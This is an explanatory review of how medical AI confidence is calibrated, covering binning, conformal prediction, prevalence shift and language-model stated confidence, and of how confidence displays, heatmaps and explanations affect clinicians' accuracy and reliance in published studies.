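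A single temperature cannot correct every pattern of errors. In the X-ray example, if there are two possible answers, a temperature of 1.7 would correct the 95% figure to 85%, but it would also lower the 75% figure, which was already right, to 66%.

Histogram binning can handle this pattern. Developers sort the known cases into bins, as they would to calculate the ECE, and replace the confidence in each bin with the share of its cases that the software got right. The software then displays 85% instead of 95% and 80% instead of 85%, while 75% stays the same. Each bin needs enough cases for a reliable estimate. On the same photographs, histogram binning reduced the ECE to 2.7%, but Guo and colleagues found that such methods can change which answer comes first, which lowers accuracy.

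Neither method would help with the faint nodules. After histogram binning, the AI would display 80% confidence for both large and faint nodules, although it is right on 96% of the large ones and 64% of the faint ones.

### Lists with a guarantee

Instead of correcting a probability, developers can have the AI list every plausible diagnosis. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains conformal prediction, which produces lists that contain the true diagnosis for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%.

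Suppose a developer has 500 skin lesions with known diagnoses that the AI did not see in training. For each lesion, the developer records the probability the AI gave the true diagnosis, then ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest. The cutoff is the 451st probability, because 90% of 501 (the 500 lesions plus the next patient's) is 450.9, which the method rounds up. Say this cutoff is 7%. For each new patient, the AI then lists every diagnosis it gives a probability of at least 7%. If it gives 70% to a harmless mole, 20% to melanoma and 6% to a keratosis, the list is "mole or melanoma". If it gives 91% to a mole and 5% to melanoma, the list is "mole".

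If new patients resemble the 500, the true diagnosis will be on the list at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the AI's probabilities are poor, but the lists will then be long or uninformative.

The 90% guarantee is an average over patients, so the list for a particular patient can have a higher or lower chance of containing the true diagnosis. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give the example of a clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black. Lists that contain the true diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and 62% of the Black patients still meet the 90% target. In their own test with seven skin conditions, the lists met the target overall because they exceeded it for ordinary moles, but they fell short for every other condition, including melanoma.

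Developers can set a separate cutoff for each group or disease, but they then need enough known cases of each, and these are hardest to get for rare diseases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual without assumptions about how the data are distributed.

The average coverage is taken over different possible sets of calibration cases, so the coverage at any one hospital depends partly on which cases it happened to use. A hospital that sets its cutoff once, with 500 cases, will usually end up with true coverage between about 87% and 93%.

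Lists are least useful when there are only two possible answers. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways an AI can reach 90% coverage when a sample is either benign or malignant. In the first, it gives a single correct answer for 80% of samples, a single wrong answer for 10%, and "benign or malignant" for the remaining 10%. In the second, it answers "benign or malignant" for 90% of samples and gives a single wrong answer for the other 10%, so it reaches 90% coverage even though all its definite answers are wrong.

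### Why calibration fails in use

All these corrections assume that future patients resemble the ones the developers used. The simplest way this assumption can fail is a change in how common the disease is. Suppose developers calibrated an AI on images, half of which showed cancer, and it now gives a patient an 80% probability of cancer, or odds of 4:1. Since the starting odds were 1:1, the image has a likelihood ratio of 4. In a clinic where one patient in ten has cancer, the starting odds are 1:9, so the correct odds are 4:9, a probability of 31%.

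Temperature scaling cannot repair this, because it leaves an output of 50% at 50% whatever the temperature, and in this clinic that output should become 10%. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) found that across 30 medical imaging tasks, calibration error grew as the mix of diagnoses moved away from the one in development, even with temperature scaling. The error stayed close to zero when they also added a constant to the score for each diagnosis and fitted the correction to the expected prevalence.

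A hospital can make this correction from an estimate of how common each disease is, without any new labeled images. But the method assumes that each disease looks the same in both places. Few researchers seem to consider recalibration. Of 53 publications that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned it.

When a new scanner or a different population changes how a disease appears in the data, a better estimate of prevalence does not help. Mehrtens and colleagues trained an AI on tissue slides from three clinics and tested it on slides from two others, where its lists of possible answers included the correct one less often than the target rate. After they recalibrated it with 1,000 images from the new clinics, it met the target again.

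*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease with a coverage target of 90%. In one comparison, coverage fell from 97% on the original data to 22% in a different hospital population. Two of the models gave a single definite answer for at least 99% of the new patients, but were wrong for about three quarters of those patients.

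The paper treats such a collapse as a useful warning for whoever runs the system. But the warning works only if someone knows the true diagnoses, including those of patients the AI did not flag.

Gradual change is harder to notice than sudden change. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) proposes that vendors make an explicit promise about calibration and that hospitals verify it, both overall and for groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or type of disease. Hospitals would check every year and whenever the software or the patient population changed. If the calibration error rose materially above its level at deployment, the hospital would recalibrate the AI, look for the cause or suspend its use.

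Small samples limit what such checks can find. If outputs with 95% confidence are right only 85% of the time, 20 of them will contain three errors on average instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The problem becomes obvious only with a sample of about 200, which would contain about 30 errors instead of 10. Kelly acknowledges that some subgroups will be too small to analyze. With annual checks, clinicians could also have wrong figures for most of a year if nobody notices that the patient population has changed.

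### Confidence figures from language models

An image classifier computes a probability for each diagnosis, but a language model writes text, and its confidence can be estimated in several ways. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods of three kinds. Some use the probabilities the model computes as it writes, some measure how well repeated answers agree, and others use the confidence the model states when asked.

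A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer to an exam question is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as a measure of the model's confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared this measure with the confidence that models stated, using about 2,500 US medical licensing questions and nine models from 2024 or earlier. For GPT-4o, a right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one 87% of the time, compared with 70% for stated confidence. Token probabilities did better for all nine models.

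This method has not become standard. Some companies do not give users the probabilities, and *Just how sure are you?* (2026) notes that these probabilities become less reliable after training on human feedback, a usual step in building a chatbot. They can also be too extreme to be informative. When language models checked PET/CT reports for errors in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), nearly all their probabilities were close to 0 or 1. And when a model writes out a full diagnosis, the probability of that exact wording is not the probability that the diagnosis is right.

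Asking the model for a percentage is easier, and newer models give more accurate percentages. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an expected calibration error of 0.198 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.086. Claude Opus improved from 0.124 in version 4.1 to 0.069 in version 4.6.

Results on medical exam questions are similar. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average ECE of 0.060 and GPT-5 had 0.063, while the older GPT-4o had 0.127. Part of this error is noise, because even a perfectly calibrated model could show an ECE of 0.02 to 0.05 by chance with only 100 questions per specialty.

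The models' average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where they were consistently overconfident. A clinician who works in only one specialty could not see this difference from a single figure for a model.

Good calibration on exam questions may also not predict good calibration on images. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same models on 94 ultrasound quiz cases. ECE was 0.468 for GPT-4o, 0.340 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.176 for GPT-5. Claude had answered 89% of the exam questions correctly, but its first answer was right in only 49% of the ultrasound cases, and its confidence did not fall nearly enough to match. A model that always states 90% confidence will look well calibrated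 on any test where it is right about 90% of the time.

In other image studies, the models' confidence hardly varied. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), the models' average confidence in their first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5. Their confidence barely correlated with that of three dermatologists on the same cases (0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6). A rule that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore miss many cases the dermatologists found difficult.

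*From ABCD to AI*, a study of melanoma images, compared AI models' stated confidence in right and wrong diagnoses. Gemini 3 averaged 86% when it was right and 84% when it was wrong, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 each averaged 83% when right and 75% when wrong. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, which tested chatbots on heart tracings, Gemini averaged 93.9% when right and 92.7% when wrong. Its Brier score of 0.400 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

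ChatGPT's Brier score in the same study was 0.230, and the researchers conclude that it was better calibrated. But a Brier score also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and ChatGPT did little better than Gemini at that. Its confidence averaged 75.1% when it was right and 72.7% when it was wrong, so a clinician who saw either figure would learn almost nothing about whether to check the tracing again.

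### Asking the same question twenty times

A language model can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so how much its answers agree is another possible sign of its confidence. Han and colleagues asked each model every ultrasound question 20 times. Their agreement score is 1 if all 20 answers are the same and 0 if they are spread evenly over the five options. The table compares this score with the confidence each model stated in its first answer. The AUC is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one.

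| Model | AUC, stated | AUC, agreement | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.755 | 0.176 | 0.140 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.779 | 0.208 | 0.119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.671 | 0.340 | 0.266 |

Agreement helped most with Gemini, whose stated confidence was nearly useless for recognizing its errors. For the other two models, the differences in AUC are too small to be informative with only 94 cases. The researchers also combined agreement with stated confidence, multiplying the share of the 20 answers that chose an option by the average confidence stated for it. This gave the highest AUC for GPT-5 (0.767) and Gemini (0.826), but they devised the formula on the same 94 cases and have not yet tested it on others.

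Asking a model for repeated answers to the same case is slow. GPT-5 took an average of 29 minutes per case to give twenty answers, compared with 71 seconds to give one. Ten answers seemed to be enough, and a hospital could generate them at the same time, but it would still pay for each one.

Agreement across a model's repeated answers is also misleading when the model keeps making the same mistake. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, models including o1 and DeepSeek-R1 gave consistent answers far more often than correct ones. If a model misreads a scan in the same way 20 times, its agreement score is perfect. Agreement among 20 radiologists would be much stronger evidence, because they trained on different patients and would be less likely to share a blind spot.

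## What happens when clinicians see the AI's confidence

Even well-calibrated confidence improves diagnosis only if it makes clinicians treat some outputs differently from others. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 95% of large lung nodules and 65% of faint ones, the two kinds are equally common, and a radiologist reading alone is right on 75% of each. If she knows only that the AI is right 80% of the time, her best policy is to always follow it, which makes her right 80% of the time. If the screen shows 95% for large nodules and 65% for faint ones, she can follow the AI on the large ones and keep her own answer on the faint ones, which raises her accuracy to 85%.

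The confidence figures don't help her if she also finds faint nodules hard. If she is right on only 60% of them, she should still follow the AI on both kinds. So when an experiment finds no benefit from displayed confidence, the clinicians may have ignored it, or even using it well may not have helped. To tell these apart, researchers need to show clinicians the same advice with and without the AI's confidence, and count how often they follow correct and incorrect advice in each condition. None of the next three experiments did all of this with clinicians.

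### Trust, speed and accuracy

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 US health professionals, most of them radiologists, classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They read ten images alone, then ten in each of four rounds with an 81% accurate AI. The first of these rounds showed only the AI's diagnosis. The other three added its probability for each option, and the last two also highlighted the suspected tumor. The researchers called a top probability of 90% or more "high confidence" and anything lower "low confidence", and compared both with the round that showed only the diagnosis.

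Low AI confidence lowered trust by 0.16 points and agreement with the AI by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, and participants spent longer on those images. High confidence raised trust and agreement by about 0.1 points each, too little to distinguish from chance. According to the paper's abstract, however, high confidence "substantially increased trust" and led to overreliance.

The p-values for the two accuracy figures behind the claim about overreliance appear to have been swapped. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there is no real effect.) The paper reports that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points with low confidence (p = 0.675). If both p-values were correct, the second estimate would be about thirty times less precise than the first. The high- and low-confidence estimates are about equally precise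 for trust, agreement and time, and swapping the p-values would make them about equally precise for accuracy too. The significant fall would then be the one for low-confidence images, which were probably harder for everyone.

Even if the fall in accuracy is as printed, it does not establish overreliance, because Rezaeian and colleagues did not separately count how often participants followed wrong advice. All participants also completed the rounds in the same order, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the differences.

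Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, tested showing an AI's uncertainty as a heatmap instead of a number. The AI outlines the infected area on an MRI scan. To estimate its uncertainty, it analyzes each scan many times with random parts of the network switched off, and the heatmap colors the areas where the results vary. Nine physicians reviewed 30 scans each, half with the heatmap and half without. With the heatmap, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Trust rose most among residents, by 0.9 points, and least among the most senior physicians, by 0.4.

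This experiment measured physicians' trust and speed but not their accuracy. The physicians rated the AI's outlines without correcting them or making a diagnosis. The researchers chose the scans so that a third had relatively poor outlines. Well-calibrated trust would have fallen on those and risen on the rest, but the paper reports only averages, so readers can't tell whether it did. The physicians also rated the outlines higher when they saw the heatmap (3.7 compared with 3.4), although the heatmap does not change the outline. Displaying uncertainty may therefore be enough to reassure people.

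The heatmap marked the faulty area in four of the AI's five obvious failures, but the researchers did not test whether the physicians noticed. The faster review is a benefit only if the physicians saved time on the good outlines. Duan and colleagues suggest that scans with low uncertainty could go straight to automated measurement, but by their figures about one in ten of those scans would have an unreliable outline.

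The interface study *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) did find that accuracy improved, but its 108 participants were not clinicians and had no medical expertise in diabetes. For each of 20 pairs of meals, they first chose on their own which was better for someone with type 2 diabetes. They then saw the AI's choice and could change their answer, and could change it again after seeing one of six aids. One group of 18 saw the AI's confidence beside an estimate of their own chance of being right.

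When participants first saw the AI's choice, they could not tell good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer in 42% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right (RAIR), and kept their own in 54% of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong (RSR). These rates add up to about 95%, slightly below the 100% that random switching would produce. The group that then saw confidence figures became significantly more accurate, and relied more on correct advice and less on wrong advice. Their average trust rating barely moved, from 5.2 to 5.0, so a researcher who measured only trust would have missed these improvements.

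Two other aids did not significantly improve accuracy. In one, the AI posed questions, and in the other, participants were asked to rate their own confidence and the AI's. But these results compare each group with its own earlier answers, so they do not show that confidence figures work better than the other aids. The confidence display also had an advantage it would not have in a clinic, because the language model that estimated each participant's chance of being right had the correct answer in its instructions.

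A confidence display cannot warn clinicians about errors the AI makes with high confidence. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) included such errors in a test where five medical experts judged an AI's labels for blood cells. The researchers concluded that uncertainty scores alone were not enough to prevent overconfidence in the AI.

### The clinician's own confidence

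A clinician's confidence in her final diagnosis can also be well or badly calibrated, like the AI's. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* measures this with the over-under index, a person's average confidence minus her average accuracy. A radiologist who is 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time scores +0.15. If an AI raises her confidence to 88% and her accuracy to 67%, her diagnoses improve, but she becomes more overconfident, scoring +0.21. Overconfidence matters because a clinician who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague or order another test.

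In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents graded mammograms of 223 breasts alone. After a four-week break, they graded them again with the AI's output and their own first answers. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of the 2,230 readings, nearly always upward, while the BI-RADS category changed in 9.7%. They rated their confidence as 4 or 5 out of 5 in 81% of the later readings, up from 70%. Their exact agreement with two expert radiologists went from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

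The residents did improve on the distinction that matters most for biopsy, recognizing 82.3% of the breasts that the experts had graded as suspicious, up from 72.0%, without raising more false alarms. But in 325 readings only their confidence changed, and for 83% of these they said it changed because they trusted the AI over their first judgment. They rarely said that the AI had shown them something they had overlooked.

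No group read the mammograms a second time without AI. A second look alone can make people more confident, especially when their first answer is on the screen, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the AI.

The endoscopy trial by Roser and colleagues handles this problem better, because some participants used the AI in the first round and lost it in the second. When they lost it, their accuracy did not fall, possibly because they remembered what the AI had shown them, but their confidence did.

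Endoscopists in that trial seemed to gain confidence even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their average confidence in these cases rose from 2.8 to 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with a rise from 3.4 to 4.2 when they changed a wrong answer to a right one. The AI had been right in 11 of the cases where they switched to a wrong answer. With only 31 such cases in total, the rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign that their confidence fell.

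*Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared confidence in right and wrong answers about tooth decay. Six dental students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists graded 369 tooth surfaces on X-rays, first alone and then, at least four weeks later, with an AI that marked suspected decay. Without the AI, all three groups were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With it, they became more confident in both cases. The difference shrank for the students and general dentists, so their confidence became a poorer guide to which answers they should check. The dental radiologists kept a clearer difference.

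The AI found only 55% of the decayed surfaces but rarely marked a healthy one. The dentists and radiologists moved toward the same pattern when they used it. General dentists found 64% of the decay with the AI and 72% without it, and radiologists found 70% with it and 78% without it. Both groups raised fewer false alarms. They became more confident, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. This study also lacked a second reading without AI.

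In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, the confidence of physicians and medical students rose from 3.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale when they received advice from a made-up AI system. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were somewhat more confident with the AI than without it, but their confidence was not related to whether the AI was right.

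Showing the AI's confidence might limit this effect, since most of these tools didn't show it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of AI advice in general, found that people felt surer of their decisions when the AI was more certain. The AI's certainty affected them more than the correctness of its advice did, which would be sensible if that certainty were well calibrated. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues recommend maps that show where the AI is unsure, but the physicians who saw such a map of the spine trusted the AI more on average.

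### Learning from an AI that is too cautious

If people's confidence moves toward the AI's, an AI could help correct overconfidence. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 US adults recruited online who were new to the task. They judged the probability that white blood cells were blasts, immature cells that are a sign of cancer when there are too many of them. For the first 100 cells, they learned the correct answer after each judgment. For the next 100, they saw the output of a 94% accurate AI instead of the correct answer. They then judged 180 cells without any help.

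All participants saw output from the same AI, but in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given how often the AI was right. Another saw corrected probabilities, more than 80% of which were either at most 10% or at least 90%. The third saw only the labels "blast" and "non-blast".

The group that saw the overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, the average squared gap between their stated probabilities and how often the cells were blasts, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the error in the other two groups did not measurably change. All three groups began with an accuracy of about 70% and gained about three percentage points.

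This happened because the AI was more accurate than the participants. Nearly half of their first answers were at most 10% or at least 90%, far too extreme for people who were wrong about three times in ten. An AI that is right 94% of the time should be that sure about most cells, so its well-calibrated probabilities gave them no reason to be less extreme. The cautious version's certainty was closer to what the participants' own accuracy justified. Those who saw it copied its general level of certainty but did not learn which cells were difficult, since their ability to tell blasts from other cells improved no more than the other groups' did.

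The same cautious display could lead to bad decisions while the AI is in use. Suppose half of all cells are blasts, the AI's evidence justifies a 95% probability that one cell is a blast, and a person who examined the cell independently puts the probability at 20%. Bayes' rule multiplies odds of 19:1 by odds of 1:4, which gives 19:4, or 83%. If the screen shows a cautious 75% instead, she multiplies 3:1 by 1:4 and gets 43%, so she would reject a correct answer she should have accepted.

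A perfect AI would be well calibrated only if it always gave 0% or 100%. Its output would then be the same as the correct answer, and earlier research found that learning the correct answer after each case does not improve people's calibration. The most useful probability for making a decision can therefore be a poor one for teaching calibration. To avoid misleading users, the researchers suggest keeping the calibrated figure available and labeling any adjusted figure as a teaching aid.

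The participants were novices, and the researchers tested them in the same session, which took about an hour. Radiology residents may start out less overconfident, and a cautious display would make an underconfident resident worse.

### Percentages, categories, ranges and abstention

Some evidence supports showing clinicians the AI's confidence as a percentage. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which confidence scores made AI-assisted diagnosis more accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists confidence signals, good explanations and feedback on performance as features linked to better-calibrated trust, but the separate contribution of confidence signals is unclear. The ultrasound experiment adds evidence that a low percentage makes clinicians more cautious, but not that it makes them more accurate.

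Categories such as "low suspicion" also influence clinicians in the intended direction. The mammography AI sorted breasts into four levels of suspicion, and residents changed their BI-RADS category more often at the higher levels.

| AI's output | Readings | Share changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No findings | 1,460 | 5.4% | 12 | 67 |
| Low suspicion | 70 | 8.6% | 1 | 5 |
| Medium suspicion | 370 | 17.6% | 49 | 16 |
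| High suspicion | 330 | 20.0% | 63 | 3 |

Of the 216 changes, 131 brought the resident closer to the experts and 80 took the resident further away. But Cîrlig and colleagues did not compare the four levels with a percentage or a plain mark, so they cannot say whether the format helped.

An unsteady display can convey uncertainty even if nobody designed it to. In the endoscopy trial, the heatmap sometimes stayed on a suspicious area and sometimes flickered. It was steady in 82% of the cases where endoscopists changed a wrong answer to a right one, but in only 38% of the cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. It is unknown whether the endoscopists took the flickering as a warning.

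The evidence on ranges, such as "60% to 85%", is more general. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which people made better decisions with an estimate and a range than with an estimate alone, but does not tie that finding to diagnosis.

The remaining option is for the AI to give no answer when it is unsure. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this option in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 US clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. The AI scored each cause from 0 to 100, and the clinicians chose treatments.

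In cases the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its confidence scores. Seeing the scores therefore did not protect them from bad advice. For another group, the software hid the scores in these cases and displayed "the model defers to you". This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment than they did without AI. The increase in missed treatment was largest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice.

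Before they began, clinicians in this group had to confirm that a hidden score did not mean the AI had ruled out the condition, but they may still have taken it that way. They also still saw scores for the other causes, and a high score for heart failure, for example, could have made pneumonia seem unnecessary as an explanation.

The software in the experiment also abstained better than a real system could, because Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. It hid every wrong score, and only 11% of the hidden scores were correct. A real AI would have to rely on its own confidence, so it would still show its most confident errors. The researchers also point out that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure, so abstention could raise accuracy and still leave some patients worse off.

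## What explanations and cited sources do to reliance

A confidence figure can show a clinician how much to doubt an output, but not where the mistake might be. If an AI calls a lung nodule malignant with 90% confidence and the radiologist disagrees, she can weigh the AI's accuracy against her own, but she has nothing else to examine. An explanation or a cited source might let her find the error, but it might also make a wrong answer more convincing.

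### Which features can expose an error

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, list five kinds of explanation: the reasons for one output, the model's general logic, the change that would have altered the output, the probability that the output is right, and similar cases. This list sorts explanations by content, but sorting transparency features by the question they answer shows more directly what a clinician can do with them.

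| Question | Examples | Can it expose an error in this patient's case? |
|---|---|---|
| Why this output? | Heatmap, list of influential findings, step-by-step reasoning | Sometimes, if it includes something the clinician can see is false |
| On what evidence? | Guideline passage, laboratory value, similar case with a confirmed diagnosis | Yes, if she reads it and can judge whether it supports the answer |
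| How was the system tested? | Accuracy in a trial, number and type of patients | No, because it is the same for every patient |
| Where does it fail? | Known weakness on faint nodules or on images from one scanner | Only as a reason to look harder |

Suppose the AI classifies a nodule as malignant and gives the explanation that it is 12 mm wide and has a spiky edge. The radiologist can measure the nodule, and if it is 6 mm wide, she has found a mistake. A heatmap gives her less to check. If it highlights a rib, the AI has probably made a mistake, but if it highlights the nodule, she learns only that the AI used the right part of the image, which it could still have misjudged.

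Different explanations can also expose different errors in the same task. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compared three ways of explaining how an AI had determined a cancer's stage. One let radiologists verify individual lesions but not how the AI got from the lesions to the stage. Another exposed errors in the overall decision, but radiologists found it abstract and hard to interpret. They most trusted the explanation that resembled their own clinical reasoning.

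Knowing an AI's test results and weaknesses helps a clinician decide how much to trust it before she looks at its output. If she knows that it is right on only 65% of faint nodules, she has a reason to check every one, but she still doesn't know which ones it got wrong. Test results can also be hard to relate to clinical work. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians scored and ranked case analyses by language models and by other physicians. Models with higher benchmark scores seemed more capable to them, but each further gain in score made less difference.

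Clinicians mostly want to know why the AI gave a particular output. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review, found this interest in 12 studies, 11 of which mentioned the features behind an output and their importance. But this interest does not show that such explanations help clinicians catch errors.

### Heatmaps and a biased AI

Early researchers mostly studied whether explanations raised trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and found only ten that measured this with practicing clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five studies and made no difference in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the kind of explanation. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

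More trust is an improvement only if it goes to the right outputs. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations raised clinicians' trust in an AI's diagnoses by 17.5%. But the clinicians trusted its high-confidence and low-confidence diagnoses equally (average scores of 6.95 and 6.96), even though the display showed the AI's confidence. They trusted diagnoses they agreed with (7.55) much more than those they disagreed with (4.8).

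Two of the studies in the review by Rosenbacke and colleagues examined how physicians and pharmacists use explanations when they prescribe cancer drugs. Some skipped the explanations because they were long, seemed redundant or delayed the decision. Others misunderstood them or used them to look for confirmation of what they already thought. In the second study, the 41 participants were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them recognize incorrect recommendations.

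A 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty AI. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged the cause of each patient's respiratory failure. They saw two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate AI and three with an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps on the chest X-rays.

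The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an AI that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, so a clinician who understood them had good reason to ignore the AI's output.

The heatmaps did little to offset the biased AI's effect on clinicians' accuracy. Without AI, clinicians were 73% accurate. The biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. That difference could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but they clearly did not restore all the lost accuracy. With the accurate AI, clinicians gained 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them.

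Jabbour has suggested that clinicians did not necessarily understand what the heatmaps meant. A heatmap shows where the AI found its evidence, but if that place is wrong, the clinician has to work out why. Explanations that use familiar medical terms or compare the patient with known cases leave less to work out. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies. In several of them, these kinds of explanation were linked to better decisions as well as better opinions of the AI. Heatmaps and similar methods more often improved clinicians' opinions, while their effect on decisions was unclear. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile".

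Results for diagnostic performance are just as mixed when all kinds of explanation are combined. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, found that explanations improved performance in 5 of 13 studies, had no effect in 6 and made it worse in 2. In some studies, clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained wrong advice, which is the effect a useful explanation should have.

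### Reasoning and lists from a language model

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which a clinician may find easier to check than colors on an X-ray. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a medical journal, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from options.

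The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One worked without AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4 output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct any errors in the output.

The table gives each group's gain in accuracy over the radiologists without AI, and how often its diagnoses matched the AI's. When the AI gave a list, its first entry counts as its diagnosis. The table shows ranges because the researchers also recorded whether the explanation was correct.

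| Format | AI's accuracy | Gain over no AI | Matched when AI was right | Matched when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was too large to attribute to chance. Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses did not clearly do better than those without AI, and they gave the AI's wrong answer far more often than the other groups did. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis listed was wrong, the right one was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other diagnoses.

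The AI's accuracy also differed between formats, however. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, 15 with a diagnosis only and 13 with the list. If about nine in ten radiologists follow a right answer, one more right answer in 20 cases can raise a group's accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. The AI's higher accuracy could therefore explain more than half of step-by-step reasoning's 7.2-point lead over the diagnosis alone, and all of its 9.7-point lead over the list.

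The researchers checked for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning stayed ahead of both other formats when they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But its advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The sentence reporting the results is garbled, but accuracy appears to have been 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the diagnosis only and 77.6% without AI.

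These percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases. With accuracy that high, the AI was probably right in all or nearly all of them, so this check can't show whether reasoning helps radiologists notice errors. It does suggest that when the AI is right, the format matters much less than the headline result implies.

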